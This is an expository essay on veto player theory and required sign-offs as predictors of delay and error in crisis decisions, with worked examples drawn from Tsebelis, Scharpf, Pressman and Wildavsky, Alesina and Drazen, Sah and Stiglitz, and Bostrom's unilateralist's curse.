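# Veto players and required sign-offs as predictors of delay in crises

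## Veto players, veto points and required sign-offs

Governments, hospitals, armies and companies have rules about who must agree before anyone takes an emergency measure. A health minister may need the agreement of the cabinet, the finance ministry, parliament and the regions before closing schools. A duty officer may need several signatures, each in turn, before issuing a public warning. The rules exist because a second or third reader can catch a rash step, but following them takes time. How much later does a measure come when five parties must agree than when one of them can order it alone, and how many mistakes do the other four prevent?

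Political scientists have studied a closely related question since the early 1990s, mostly in the context of ordinary legislation. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term *veto player* for a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the *status quo*, the policy or state of affairs that holds until someone makes a new decision. Tsebelis distinguishes institutional veto players, whose position comes from a constitution, like the House, the Senate and the President in the United States, from partisan ones, which are the parties in a coalition government. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, used the number of veto players to compare countries that older classifications had put in separate categories. Italy and the United States have different regime types and party systems, but both have many veto players, while Britain and Greece have one each.

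Inside an organisation or a ministry, the practical unit is the *sign-off*, one required approval in a procedure. Officials may seek sign-offs in series (one after another) or in parallel (all at the same time). Under a *quorum rule*, approval from any k of n parties is enough, for instance three of five. Sign-offs are easy to count from a flow chart. The separate veto players who control them are harder to count, and the two numbers can differ a good deal.

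### The win set

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures a country's protection against an epidemic, where 0 is none and 10 is the most anyone could organise. Each player has an ideal point on the scale and prefers outcomes closer to it. The status quo is 2. Player A's ideal point is 4, so A prefers anything between 2 and 6 to the status quo, because 2 and 6 are equally far from 4. Player B's ideal point is 8, so B prefers anything above 2. If both must agree, they can only replace the status quo with something between 2 and 6. This range is the *win set*, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Whoever makes the proposal can choose any point within it, so A would propose 4 and B would propose something just below 6.

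What a third player does to the win set depends on where that player stands.

| Players who must agree | Ideal points | Win set (status quo = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 8 | between 2 and 6 |
| A, B and C | 4, 8 and 6 | between 2 and 6 |
| A, B and D | 4, 8 and 3 | between 2 and 4 |
| A, B and E | 4, 8 and 1 | empty |

Adding C changes nothing, adding D halves the room for change, and adding E, who wants less protection than already exists, rules out any change. Tsebelis therefore claimed only that the win set does not *increase* as the number of players who must agree rises. Any option that satisfies n + 1 players must also satisfy the first n, so an extra player may remove options but cannot add any.

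The distance between veto players matters as well as their number. If B stays at 8 and the other player's ideal point moves away from B, from 6 to 4 to 3, the upper end of the win set falls from 10 to 6 to 4, even though there are still two veto players.

Tsebelis calls a player like C *absorbed*. A player beyond B, say at 10, would also change nothing while the status quo is 2, but only because of where the status quo happens to be. If it were 9, A and B could agree on anything between 7 and 9, and the player at 10 would block all of it, while C would still make no difference. The absorption rule holds in any number of dimensions, and *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a player's ideal point lies inside the shape spanned by the other players' ideal points, and that this player prefers the status quo while all the others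 prefer some alternative X. The plane that crosses the line between the status quo and X at its midpoint, at a right angle, would then have this player on one side and all the others on the other. That is impossible for a player inside the shape.

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He starts with the bodies named in the constitution, replaces a chamber with its parties if the same parties always form the majority, and then removes the absorbed players. His French example shows why the last step matters. A government ordinance in France requires the same number of signatures, including the President's, whether or not the President and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. When they do, the President's signature is a formality. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to bring in the same measures as ordinary laws,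 which did not require his agreement.

Many veto players are chambers or committees that decide by majority, and these are easier to satisfy if their members disagree. Tsebelis expresses this through the *yolk*, a small central region of a committee's ideal points, with radius r. If the status quo lies at distance d from the centre of the yolk, everything a majority might prefer to it lies within d + 2r of that centre. The radius is zero for a single person and tends to grow as a committee's members differ more, which leaves more room for a deal.

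Quorum rules work in a similar way. Suppose five parties have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with the status quo again at 2. If all five must agree, nothing can change. If any three suffice, everything between 2 and 6 has enough support, and no single party is a veto player. But if the parties at 3, 4 and 6 form a fixed coalition and vote only together, each becomes a veto player, and the range shrinks to between 2 and 4.

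### Veto points, and formal and effective vetoes

Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, started from the procedure instead of the players. A law must be approved at each of several stages, and a *veto point* is a stage at which someone can block it, whoever that is. She sought to explain the political power of doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland. In all three countries, the profession held a legal monopoly, and elite private practitioners objected to national health insurance and to limits on their fees. Swedish doctors had the least success, although they were the scarcest, at 89 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1958 against 141 in Switzerland, which should have given them the most leverage.

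Immergut argues that Swedish doctors could not reverse a decision once ministers had made it, because the government had a secure and disciplined majority in parliament. Swiss doctors never had to strike because they could threaten to call a referendum. In the French Fourth Republic, unstable parliamentary majorities gave doctors a chance to block legislation. The constitution of 1958 removed that chance by letting the government legislate without parliament, and within two years of taking office the de Gaulle government had imposed fee controls and reorganised the hospitals.

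The Swedish parliament kept its right to reject these bills throughout, but Immergut, in *The rules of the game*, describes its approval as a rubber stamp and places the "effective point of decision" with the executive. The distinction is also useful outside parliaments. A *formal veto* exists in the rules, while an *effective veto* is one that its holder can and does use in the case at hand. A credible threat may count as use, as it did for the Swiss doctors. Whether a formal veto becomes effective depends on circumstances outside the rules. For example, *Veto points revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, traces an opposition's ability to block the government to how settled the party system is.

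This result makes it harder to predict delay from a count of approvals, because a count taken from a statute or an organisation chart is a count of formal vetoes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) found the same weakness across the research literature. Scholars had trouble identifying the relevant veto players, showing that one was equivalent to another, and establishing what each wanted.

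### The joint-decision trap

In the examples so far, players who fail to agree keep a status quo that at least one of them likes. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) describes a setting in which failure to agree can leave all of them worse off, year after year. Scharpf wanted to explain why West German federalism and the European Community both kept producing poor policies without reforming or falling apart. His main European example was the common agricultural policy, whose guaranteed prices created surpluses that the Community had to buy. The subsidies cost more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976, about three quarters of its budget, and 16.5 billion in 1984.

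Scharpf traced such results to two conditions. The central government's decisions depend directly on the agreement of the lower-level governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. The outcome then depends heavily on the *default*, meaning what happens if the approvals do not come. When governments first consider a joint scheme, the default is that each carries on alone, so governments join only if they expect to gain. Once the scheme is running and leaving it is impossible or very damaging, the default is the existing common policy. As circumstances change, the policy fits them less and less, but a single member who still prefers it can keep it in force. Even where no common policy exists, the members may have given up the right to act on their own. If they then fail to agree, a pressing problem gets no response, joint or separate.

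Whether members escape the joint-decision trap depends on how they deal with each other. Scharpf contrasts *bargaining*, in which each government defends its own share, with *problem-solving*, in which governments look for the best common answer and settle the distribution of costs separately. Problem-solving needs trust or a sense of common vulnerability, and he thought that both systems had slid into bargaining. The rule was also hard to reform, because any change needed the consent of the governments that held the vetoes. Germany set up a commission to reform its federal system in 2003, but its members failed to agree. *No exit from the joint decision trap* (Scharpf, 2005) discusses that failure, and *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (Scharpf, 2006) returns to the general argument.

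Scharpf limited his original claim in ways that later users sometimes forget. He excluded one-off decisions and associations that members can easily leave. He also allowed that outside intervention or a dramatic decline in performance could push a system out of the trap, and a severe crisis might have that effect. In *Avoiding the 'joint-decision trap'*, Blom-Hansen (1999) studied Sweden, Norway and Denmark and compared them with France and Germany. He argued that where the central government can credibly threaten to leave the arrangement, joint decisions do not lead to a trap and become an asset instead. On this view, we can infer little from the number of parties involved unless we also know what the central government can do without them.

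The Single European Act of 1986, which introduced majority voting for many routine decisions, offers a rough test of the joint-decision trap. Scharpf doubted that the change would make much difference. In 2000, Tsebelis reported that hundreds of pieces of legislation had followed and that the Community had completed its single market within five years. In his terms, a dozen separate veto players had become one collective player. The voting rule can't explain all of this progress, because the governments also committed in the same treaty to finishing the single market by the end of 1992. Still, the episode counts against the more pessimistic reading of the trap.

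### Policy stability, delay and the effect of a crisis

Veto player theory predicts *policy stability*, which Tsebelis defines as the impossibility of significant departures from the status quo. This is different from delay. Häge points out in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* that fully informed players in the basic model compare a proposal with the status quo and decide instantly. If they all prefer some alternative, they adopt it at once, and otherwise the status quo remains. Researchers who have used the model to explain slow decisions have added an assumption, usually that negotiators eventually break a deadlock with side payments or a package deal. Häge objects that this does not explain the delay either, because players who know what everyone wants could agree on the package deal instantly too.

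His own unfinished paper replaces the static model with a simulation in which negotiators move round by round towards coalitions large enough to block a decision. Talks last longer when there are more negotiators and end sooner when the negotiators are more impatient. The initial distance between their positions has only a marginal effect, which is surprising because distance mattered a lot in the examples above. However, the simulation represents a council that decides by qualified majority, and the results may differ for a body in which each member can block a decision alone.

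Evidence from EU legislation suggests that policy stability and delay tend to go together. Drüner, Klüver and colleagues (2018) found in *The core or the winset* that a smaller win set in the Council was associated with slower decisions and less potential for policy change. Schulz and Koenig (2000) found that qualified majority voting shortened the time between proposal and decision, while the European Parliament's participation lengthened it. Both studies cover ordinary lawmaking, where a late directive seldom does serious harm, so they do not show how the same bodies behave when delay would harm everyone.

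An emergency also changes the status quo. Suppose that a new variant of the disease cuts the country's protection from 2 to 0. A and B, who could previously agree on any level between 2 and 6, can now agree on any level up to 8. Even A, B and E, who were deadlocked, now all prefer any level between 0 and 2 to no protection. The general rule, which *Institutionalized Healthcare Reform in Germany* quotes from Tsebelis's book, is that the win set is large when the status quo is far from all the veto players. A crisis can therefore make agreement easier even when the required approvals stay the same. It can also make agreement harder. If protection stood at 10 and the variant cut it to 6, A would want it lower and B would want it higher, so they could not agree on any change, although they could have agreed on any level between 6 and 10 before.

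These examples separate three results that studies of crisis decisions often lump together. In *late action*, A and B settle on 4 but take six weeks to do it. In *weak action*, A, B and D agree within the day on something just under 4 when 8 was needed. In *no action*, E refuses and protection stays where it is. A researcher who records only whether a government adopted a reform within two years will group very late action with no action and count weak action as a success. The theory covers weak action and no action most fully and lateness least, although lateness is what people in an emergency usually complain about.

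This does not imply that fewer vetoes are better, and Tsebelis does not take a side. He argues that quick decisions help when a shock such as the 1970s oil crisis disturbs something that was going well, but that restraint may be preferable when the status quo is good or the shock is beneficial. In an emergency where the default is to do nothing, an extra veto can prevent *wrongful action* (acting when one should not, as with a false alarm or a rash step) but can cause *wrongful inaction* (failing to act, or acting too late, when action was warranted). The effect reverses where the default is to act. For example, any one of five parties can end an emergency power that lapses unless all five renew it, but can also prolong one that continues until all five agree to end it.

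## Why more approvals should mean more delay

As Häge objected, the win set alone does not explain why agreement takes time. An approver may refuse at first or be unreachable. Approvers may also stall on purpose, because whoever gives way first bears the largest share of the burden, or because they suspect an emergency measure will stay in force after the crisis. Political scientists and economists have modelled most of these obstacles, and the number of approvals matters much more for some than for others.

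### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In the late 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It planned to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. The agency had the money, the local parties seemed supportive and there was little conflict. Yet after several years, according to *The EDA in Oakland*, almost nothing had happened. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984, first published 1973) blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give approvals and then stick to them.

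Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements and asked how likely all of them were to come through. If each has the same probability and none depends on the others, the chance of getting all 70 is that probability raised to the 70th power.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements at which the chance of getting them all falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
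| 0.95 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that probability theory supports a more optimistic forecast if a refusal is not final and approvers take each other into account. Suppose each approver agrees with probability 0.90, but the applicant can try once more after a refusal. The chance of getting any one approval is then 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from under 0.001 to 0.49. Allowing a third attempt raises the chance of getting all 70 to 0.93.

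Besides persistence, Bowen recommended packaging clearances together and starting a bandwagon, in which early approvals make later ones more likely. If officials bundle the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 0.90 chance of approval, the project succeeds with probability 0.35. With a bandwagon, if the first ten approvers each agree with probability 0.90 and their example raises the chance for each of the other 60 to 0.99, the project succeeds with probability 0.19. In the extreme case, 70 approvers who read the same memo and always judge it alike are no more of an obstacle than one person, and the probability is 0.90.

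The original calculation therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) went further than Bowen and found no empirical basis for the probabilities themselves. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how officials carry out a policy.

How long it takes to get every approval matters most in an emergency. If 70 approvers each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing to any request, an official who keeps asking will eventually get every approval, but will need 70/0.90, or about 78, attempts on average. At a week per attempt, that takes a year and a half. Refusals account for only about eight of those weeks. The other 70 would pass even if every approver agreed the first time, because the official asks them one after another.

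### Waiting for replies

Suppose a public warning needs sign-offs from five people, all of whom will agree once they read the request. Each takes 2 hours to reply on average. Their reply times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most replies come fairly soon and a few take very long. Under this distribution, someone who has been silent for an hour is no more likely to reply in the next minute than they were in the first minute, which makes the averages easy to work out.

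If the duty officer asks the five people one after another, the average total wait is 5 × 2 = 10 hours. If the officer asks all five at once, each replies at a rate of 0.5 per hour, so together they reply at a rate of 2.5 per hour and the first answer takes 1/2.5 = 0.4 hours on average. The time already spent waiting does not change how long the other four are expected to take, so the second answer takes another 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5 hours. The remaining three answers take a further 0.67, 1 and 2 hours. The average wait for all five is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 1 + 2 = 4.57 hours. If any three answers are enough, it is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.57 hours.

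| Rule | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 4 hours | Average wait if one of the five averages 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, in series | 10 hours | 5% | 18 hours |
| All five, in parallel | 4.57 hours | 48% | 10.93 hours |
| One named person | 2 hours | 86% | 10 hours if that person is the slow one, otherwise 2 |
| Any three of five | 1.57 hours | 98% | 1.98 hours |

The form of the sign-off rule can matter more than the number of approvers. Five approvers can take five times as long as one person, or less time than one person, depending on how the officer has to ask them. A sixth sign-off adds 2 hours in series but only 20 minutes in parallel. A quorum is also hardly affected by one very slow approver, as the last column shows, while the same person more than doubles the wait when all five must sign in parallel.

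Refusals add to the difference. If each approver independently agrees with probability 0.90, a warning has a 0.59 chance of approval when all five must agree, 0.90 when one named person must agree, and 0.99 when any three of the five must agree. A rule that lets good warnings through so easily may also let through bad ones.

These figures depend on reply times varying widely and independently. If everyone always took exactly 2 hours, both parallel rules would also take 2 hours, because the long wait for all five comes from the risk that at least one is slow. If all five are asleep or depend on the same failed phone network, a quorum is no faster than a single person. Parallel approval can also lose some of its advantage when approvers ask for changes. If the fourth approver wants different wording, the first three may have to reread the warning.

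### Waiting for the other side to pay

Approvers may also see that something must happen and still hold back. *Why are stabilizations delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) tries to explain why governments let large budget deficits continue when a *stabilisation*, such as a tax increase, could end them. In the paper's model, a shock reduces tax revenue, and the government borrows to cover much of its spending until the main social groups agree on who will pay. Delay hurts every group, but the one that gives in bears more than its share of the burden, so each has a reason to wait for another to give in first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*.

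Each day, a group weighs what it would lose by waiting against what it might gain. Call the cost of another day of waiting c. The prize, P, is the difference between the loser's share of the burden and the winner's, and H is the chance that the other group will give in that day. The group keeps waiting while

H × P > c

and concedes once the two sides are equal. The groups know their own costs but not each other's. A group with very high costs concedes at once. If the other side has not conceded by the tenth day, its costs must be lower than they might have been, and the chance that it will give in tomorrow is lower too. Sooner or later the chance is too small to justify another day's losses.

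A numerical version shows how long this can take. Suppose the whole burden is 100, of which the group that concedes pays 70 and the other 30, so the prize is 40. Each group's daily cost could be anything between 0 and 4, with equal probability. Once every type of group with a cost above x would have conceded, a group that is still holding out has a cost somewhere between 0 and x. If x falls by s per day, the chance that the group concedes that day is s/x. A group whose own cost is exactly x must be indifferent, so (s/x) × 40 = x, and therefore s = x²/40. From this it follows that a group with daily cost c holds out for

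40 × (1/c − 1/4) days.

A group that loses 4 a day gives in immediately, one that loses 2 waits 10 days, and one that loses 1 waits 30. The dispute ends when the group that loses more per day concedes, which takes 10 days on average. Half of all disputes end within about four days, but one in sixteen lasts more than 30. An outsider who saw only the long disputes might think the groups were irrational or did not understand the danger, although both were calculating correctly.

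In this example, the average delay is proportional to the prize. A 60 to 40 split would cut the delay to 5 days, and an equal split would remove it, since nobody would gain by waiting. Knowing each other's costs would also remove the delay, because the group with the higher cost would see that it could not win and would concede on the first day. A crisis that doubles the range of daily costs halves the average delay. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, used the war-of-attrition model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. They did find stabilisations more likely in times of crisis, and also more likely where the executive faced fewer constraints.

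The number of parties matters less here than one might expect. The example has two groups throughout, yet the delay ranges from nothing to more than a month depending on how they would divide the cost. The war does require that neither side can settle the matter alone, since a ruler who could assign the bill would do so on the first day. Extra parties add delay mainly when all of them must agree, because each can then hold out for a smaller share. Under a quorum rule, a party that holds out risks the others settling without it, perhaps at its expense.

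### Emergency measures that may become permanent

A party may even block a measure that it thinks is right for the moment, because the measure could outlast the crisis. Andersson and Lindvall (2018) argue in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions* that when two parties share power, an emergency measure becomes the new status quo, and the party that likes it can then veto its repeal. That party may promise beforehand not to use its veto, but it has no way to bind itself.

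Their model has two parties, A and B, and two periods. The government sets one policy, p, on a scale from 0 to 1. Andersson and Lindvall suggest financial regulation as an example, with 1 as the strictest level. A party with ideal point j gets the following utility in each period:

U = (1 − (p − j)²) × q

Here q is the quality of policy, which both parties want to be high. It starts at 1. A crisis lowers it to 1 − h in both periods unless the government sets policy at or above the required level, r, in the first period. Polarisation, α, is the distance between the two parties' ideal points, and the initial status quo is halfway between them.

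Under a single-party government, the ruling party sets policy as it likes and has an even chance of losing power before the second period. Suppose its ideal point is below r. If it averts the crisis, it gets 1 − (r − j)² in the first period. In the second period it gets 1 if it is still in power and 1 − α² if its rival has taken over, which is 1 − α²/2 on average. If it ignores the crisis, it enjoys its ideal policy in the first period, but at lower quality in both, for a total of (1 − h)(2 − α²/2). Averting the crisis is at least as good when h(2 − α²/2) ≥ (r − j)², or

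h ≥ 2(r − j)² / (4 − α²).

A party tolerates less harm before acting if the required policy is close to what it already wants. Polarisation increases the harm it will tolerate, because a party that may soon have to live under a hostile government has less reason to protect the quality of policy.

Now suppose both parties must agree, and the required level lies between the status quo and the ideal point of A, the stricter party. B, with ideal point b, knows that A will veto any later reduction, so r would apply in both periods. B gets 2(1 − (r − b)²) if it agrees and 2(1 − h)(1 − α²/4) if it refuses. It therefore agrees only when

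h ≥ (4(r − b)² − α²) / (4 − α²).

To compare the two systems, we can put A's ideal point at 0.7 and B's at 0.3, so that α is 0.4 and the status quo is 0.5. The table shows how much policy quality must be at stake before the government averts the crisis.

| Required level | A governs alone | B governs alone | A and B must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | always acts | 1.2% | always acts |
| 0.55 | always acts | 3.3% | 2.3% |
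| 0.65 | always acts | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.5% | 13.0% | 15.4% |

In the first row, the status quo is already strict enough, and A's veto stops B from relaxing it. In the second row, a small change is enough, and the coalition acts at a lower level of harm than B would alone. The coalition is slower to act than either party alone only when the crisis calls for a larger change. For required levels between the status quo and A's ideal point, B alone does better than the coalition when α is less than √2 times the distance from B's ideal point to the required level.

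The last row needs a different formula because 0.80 is more than even A wants. Both parties would lower it in the second period, but A would have more bargaining power. If A made the proposal, it could get its ideal of 0.7, while B could get the level down only to 0.6, which is as far below A's ideal as 0.80 is above it. For still more drastic measures, both parties would be so eager to leave the emergency level that the fear of lock-in would disappear, and the coalition's threshold would equal B's.

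Andersson and Lindvall reach these results without assuming that bargaining takes time. In their model, the government either acts in the first period or misses its chance, so the model describes inaction better than delayed action. They also limit the model to crises whose remedy suits one party better than the other. If both parties could avert a crisis by making equal sacrifices, they would typically do so immediately, much as an equal split ends a war of attrition.

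If fear of lock-in is the obstacle, an expiry date should help. Suppose the stricter rule lapses after the first period, restoring the old status quo, unless both parties renew it. In Andersson and Lindvall's equations, this halves the coalition's threshold in the third row of the table, from 8.6% to 4.3%, which is below the 6.4% that B would require if it governed alone. The coalition's threshold is lower because B alone would have to give up its ideal policy for a period, while B in a coalition gives up only a compromise. But the expiry date helps only if B trusts that A can't extend the measure by some other route.

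In the same model, shared power also helps with investments, which lower the quality of policy now and raise it by more later. A single ruling party may refuse to invest because its rival could be in office by the time the benefits arrive. With polarisation at 0.4, it accepts a loss of 10 now only for a later gain of at least 10.9, and with polarisation at 0.8 the gain must be at least 14.7. A coalition always invests, since the party that makes the proposal can offer terms that leave the other no worse off. Stockpiles and flood defences are such investments, so a country with many veto players might respond worse to emergencies but have fewer of them.

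### When another veto player makes change easier

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, raise another challenge: an additional veto player cannot enlarge the win set, they accept, but may also gain the right to make proposals. In the epidemic example, A alone would raise protection from 2 to 4. If B gained both a veto and the right to propose, protection would rise to just under 6, nearly twice the increase, even though there would be two veto players instead of one.

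Adding a veto player can lead to more change only if everyone wants to move in the same direction and the new player wants to go further than whoever made the proposals before. If the status quo were 5, A and B would want to move in opposite directions, so B would veto A's proposal to reduce protection to 4. In 24 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, Gehlbach and Malesky found, as they expected, that having more veto players was associated with more economic reform while the old socialist system was largely intact, and with less once the first reforms were complete.

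An emergency can resemble the early years of that transition, since a severe shock often leaves everyone wanting more protection than they have. Giving the most alarmed agency a veto would then do little by itself, but letting it draft the proposal could produce a stronger measure. Gehlbach and Malesky also think several vetoes help by making a reform hard to reverse, whereas party B in Andersson and Lindvall's model fears that a measure will be hard to reverse. Both can be right, because emergency measures, unlike market reforms, are usually meant to be temporary.

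Bluhm and Thomsson, who study how long economic declines last, also argue that restraints on power can speed up a response. In their model, a commitment problem keeps groups from cooperating in a slump, and strong constraints on the executive ease that problem, so cooperation starts earlier. Their data fit the model, since constraints have a very large effect in ethnically divided countries and almost none in homogeneous ones. However, they also find that declines last longer where there are more groups, which is a reason not to treat constraints on a government and the number of parties as one variable. Their finding on constraints also seems at odds with the finding by Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi that fewer constraints help, although closing a deficit is different from ending a slump.

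Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, object to studying a single decision in isolation. They call a policy *adaptable* if it responds adequately to shocks and *stable* if it does not change for other reasons. Veto player theory implies that countries must trade one for the other. Tommasi and colleagues point to Chile, whose policies are both more credible than Argentina's and better at adjusting to shocks. In their cross-country data, they find no negative correlation between adaptability and either stability or the number of veto players.

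Two explanations have been proposed for why more veto players might make policy easier to change. One is that decision-makers who expect to lose their seats are tempted to make their policy very hard to change, for example by writing it into the constitution. Suppose three parties compete at random for seats that each carry a veto. If there is one seat, the party that holds it has a one-in-three chance of holding a seat next time. With two seats the chance is two in three, and with three it is certain. A party that expects to keep a seat has less reason to lock in its policy, so policy remains open to change when a shock comes. Over a single period, the same example gives the usual result that more veto players make change less likely.

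The other explanation relies on repeated dealings. Parties may keep to an understanding that they will all accept necessary adjustments and not exploit them, because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it. More veto players can make the understanding easier to keep, because each has less to gain from exploiting an adjustment. Suppose ten parties normally share a budget equally. If two of them hold all the vetoes, they could split the money between themselves and take half each instead of a tenth. If five hold vetoes, each could take only a fifth, and if all ten do, nobody can gain by cheating.

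This works only for parties that expect to keep dealing with each other and can tell when someone has broken the understanding. Coalition parties that have governed together for years may meet both conditions. Five agencies that first work together during a flood probably do not, and they may doubt that they will need each other again.

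## Why more approvals can prevent wrong decisions

Each required approval is another chance to stop a bad plan, just as each one in Oakland was another chance for a widely supported plan to fail. For example, if an evacuation order is based on a faulty river gauge, a second official who checks the reading can prevent it. How much the second official helps depends on how often each official is wrong and whether they are wrong in the same cases.

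### Two fallible reviewers

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging people who share a goal but make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, an action goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one reviewer may approve it, and whatever one rejects goes on to the next. In both, the reviewers tell each other only yes or no. Sah and Stiglitz had central planning and markets in mind, but the arithmetic applies equally well to a ministry.

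Let p be the chance that a reviewer passes a warranted action, and q the chance that they pass an unwarranted one. Reviewers are useful as long as p is greater than q. The table below gives the chances of blocking a warranted action and of passing an unwarranted one when reviewers judge independently. The last column uses p = 0.95 and q = 0.30.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a warranted action | Chance of approving an unwarranted action | Example |
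|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 − p | q | 5% and 30% |
| All n must approve | 1 − pⁿ | qⁿ | 9.75% and 9% for two reviewers |
| Any one of n may approve | (1 − p)ⁿ | 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ | 0.25% and 51% for two reviewers |

The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on what a split vote means. Suppose action is warranted in 70% of cases. Two reviewers split over a warranted action in 0.7 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 6.65%, of all cases, and over an unwarranted one in 0.3 × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 12.6%. After a split vote, then, action is warranted only about a third of the time, and if both errors cost the same it is better not to act. More generally, write w for the chance that action is warranted, A for the cost of wrongful action and I for the cost of wrongful inaction. The hierarchy does better when

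(1 − w) × A × q(1 − q) > w × I × p(1 − p).

With both costs at 100, the left side is 6.3 and the right side 3.3. If wrongful action cost only 50, the polyarchy would do better. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects, which a firm can often abandon if they go badly. Nobody can call back a missile, so A is much larger for a military strike.

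Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to quorum rules. The chance that at least k of n reviewers pass a warranted action is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. For an unwarranted action, q replaces p. A committee that requires any four of five reviewers to approve blocks 2.3% of warranted actions and approves 3.1% of unwarranted ones, doing better on both counts than one reviewer or a hierarchy of two. Simple majority rule is best when reviewers are equally prone to both errors and the expected stakes on the two sides balance. The worse the typical proposal, the more approvals a committee should require. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that organisations usually lose something by using either extreme rule.

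Errors in this example almost disappear with enough independent reviewers and a quorum anywhere between 30% and 95% of them. According to Sah and Stiglitz, no organisation achieves this because reviewing is costly.

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree approved fewer purchases, made fewer bad ones and missed more good ones, as the model predicts. Csaszar considered this a demanding test because stock returns are close to random. The funds were not making emergency decisions, but the result shows the trade-off in real organisations, where politics and herding may also affect decisions.

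### When any one party can act alone

A polyarchy can also arise without being designed, when several parties each have the means to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the risks and lowers temperatures for everyone. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the country with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits determines the outcome. That estimate is likely to be too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize's value.

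In their model, each party's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, each party has a 0.16 chance of acting. The chance that at least one of n parties acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ, which is the polyarchy formula again. This is about 50% for four parties and 97% for twenty. Before 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia but had not. That year, the landowner Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

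Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If a measure has a true value of +1 and five parties must all agree, the most pessimistic party decides the outcome, and there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. A majority vote among the five reduces the chance of error to about 3% for both the harmful action and the beneficial one.

Parties that cannot hold a vote can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two parties should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore calls it a misconception that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. The original paper also suggests letting one arbitrary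 member of the group decide, such as the tallest, which works nearly as well as the adjusted thresholds. An organisation can therefore remove the bias towards action without adding sign-offs by settling who is in charge, although it then relies on only one person's judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour restraint. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but his leak revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that unilateral action may have done good mainly by offsetting too much deference to authority. If the second explanation is right, extra approvals are a poor idea in any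 organisation whose staff already hesitate to act.

### External costs and decision costs

So far, everyone involved has wanted the same outcome. In politics people often want different ones, and a veto can protect them from each other's interests as well as from mistakes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person who chooses a voting rule without knowing which issues will come up or which side of them he or she will be on. If k members of a group of N must agree to any decision, the person expects

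total cost(k) = external costs(k) + decision costs(k).

External costs are the harm a person suffers from decisions others make. They are highest when any single member can act in the group's name, and they fall to zero at unanimity, because nobody would agree to their own loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with k, the number of members who must approve, and rise steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule is the k at which the sum of the two costs is lowest. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a majority, and thought requiring 51% was not much better than requiring 49%.

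Delay does more harm in an emergency, which favours requiring fewer approvals. But emergency powers often affect property and personal liberty, and Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want something close to unanimity for such decisions. The same person might reasonably let one engineer close a bridge but insist on many signatures before the government can seize private food stocks.

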